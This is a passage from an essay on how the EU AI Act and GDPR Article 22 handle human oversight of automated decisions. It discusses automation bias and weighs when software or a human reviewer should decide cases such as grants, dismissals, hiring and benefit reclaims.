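The AI Act and the GDPR differ partly because they regulate different things. The AI Act follows the EU's approach to product safety, so it mainly concerns whether a system is fit for the market and whether its user runs it properly. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision about one person. An employer that automates openly under an exception will therefore need both oversight under the AI Act and human review under the GDPR, and neither can substitute for the other.

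*Automation Bias in the AI Act* also notes that an earlier European Parliament opinion warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. The Act's final recitals omit this warning. Green's worry applies here, because a legal duty to appoint an overseer may give many more systems an overseer who makes no difference. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. This could help, since most providers will presumably build what the standards describe.

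The Act does reduce the incentive to pretend that a human decides in another way. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems must inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person adversely affected by a significant decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it, even if the decision was not solely automated. An employer could therefore no longer avoid telling applicants about its software by adding a recruiter. Adding one could still let it avoid the right to human review, since neither article provides that right.

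The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The other systems, and simple scoring rules that do not count as AI, remain subject only to the GDPR's sharp distinction between solely automated decisions and all others.

### Which route fits which decision

Officials who apply general policies to individuals must treat everyone alike by following rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called this an "essential paradox", and Green uses it to explain why governments want both algorithms and human oversight. The more one of these two demands outweighs the other in a given decision, the easier it is to choose between software and a human.

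Open automation suits decisions in which the rule is complete, the facts are on record and a mistake is easy to reverse. A student grant calculated from registered income is an example. Two officials should calculate the same amount, a student can point to a wrong figure, and the agency can pay the difference the following month. Making an official approve each calculation would delay payments and probably catch few errors. The agency would do better to have its officials check samples and answer objections quickly.

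Before an employer dismisses someone for suspected fraud, a person with the power to accept the employee's explanation should hear it. The software may detect an odd pattern of transactions, but whether it was fraud depends on what the employee intended, which she may be able to explain quickly. If the employer is wrong, she loses her income and perhaps her reputation, and a later apology will not restore them.

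The seriousness of a decision does not by itself show that a human will make it better. The professionals in the JRC experiment chose no better than chance when they had the same data as the model. A human is worth having in a serious decision if she can learn something that isn't in the software's data, so an organisation that chooses a human decision must let her ask questions. If it doesn't have the resources for that, it should not describe her as the safeguard.

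Most job applications raise some questions that software can settle and others that need human judgement. A legal requirement to hold a driving licence requires no judgement, so an employer with a valid exception could let software refuse applicants without one, tell them that the decision was automated, and give them a week to upload a licence that the software missed. A recruiter should decide whether three short jobs in four years make someone unsuitable. Suppose such fixed requirements remove 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants. Reading the other 4,000 applications at seven minutes each takes 467 hours, or about four weeks for four recruiters who each spend six hours a day on them.

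Some organisations will find that their decisions are serious, depend on individual circumstances and are too numerous for their staff to handle individually. A benefits agency that wants to reclaim a year's childcare benefit from 20,000 families, but has enough officials to hear only 2,000 of them, cannot solve this by choosing the right legal route. Whether software decides or officials approve the whole list, nobody hears the families first. The agency should send demands only to the 2,000 families its officials can hear, and delay the rest until they can hear those families too.
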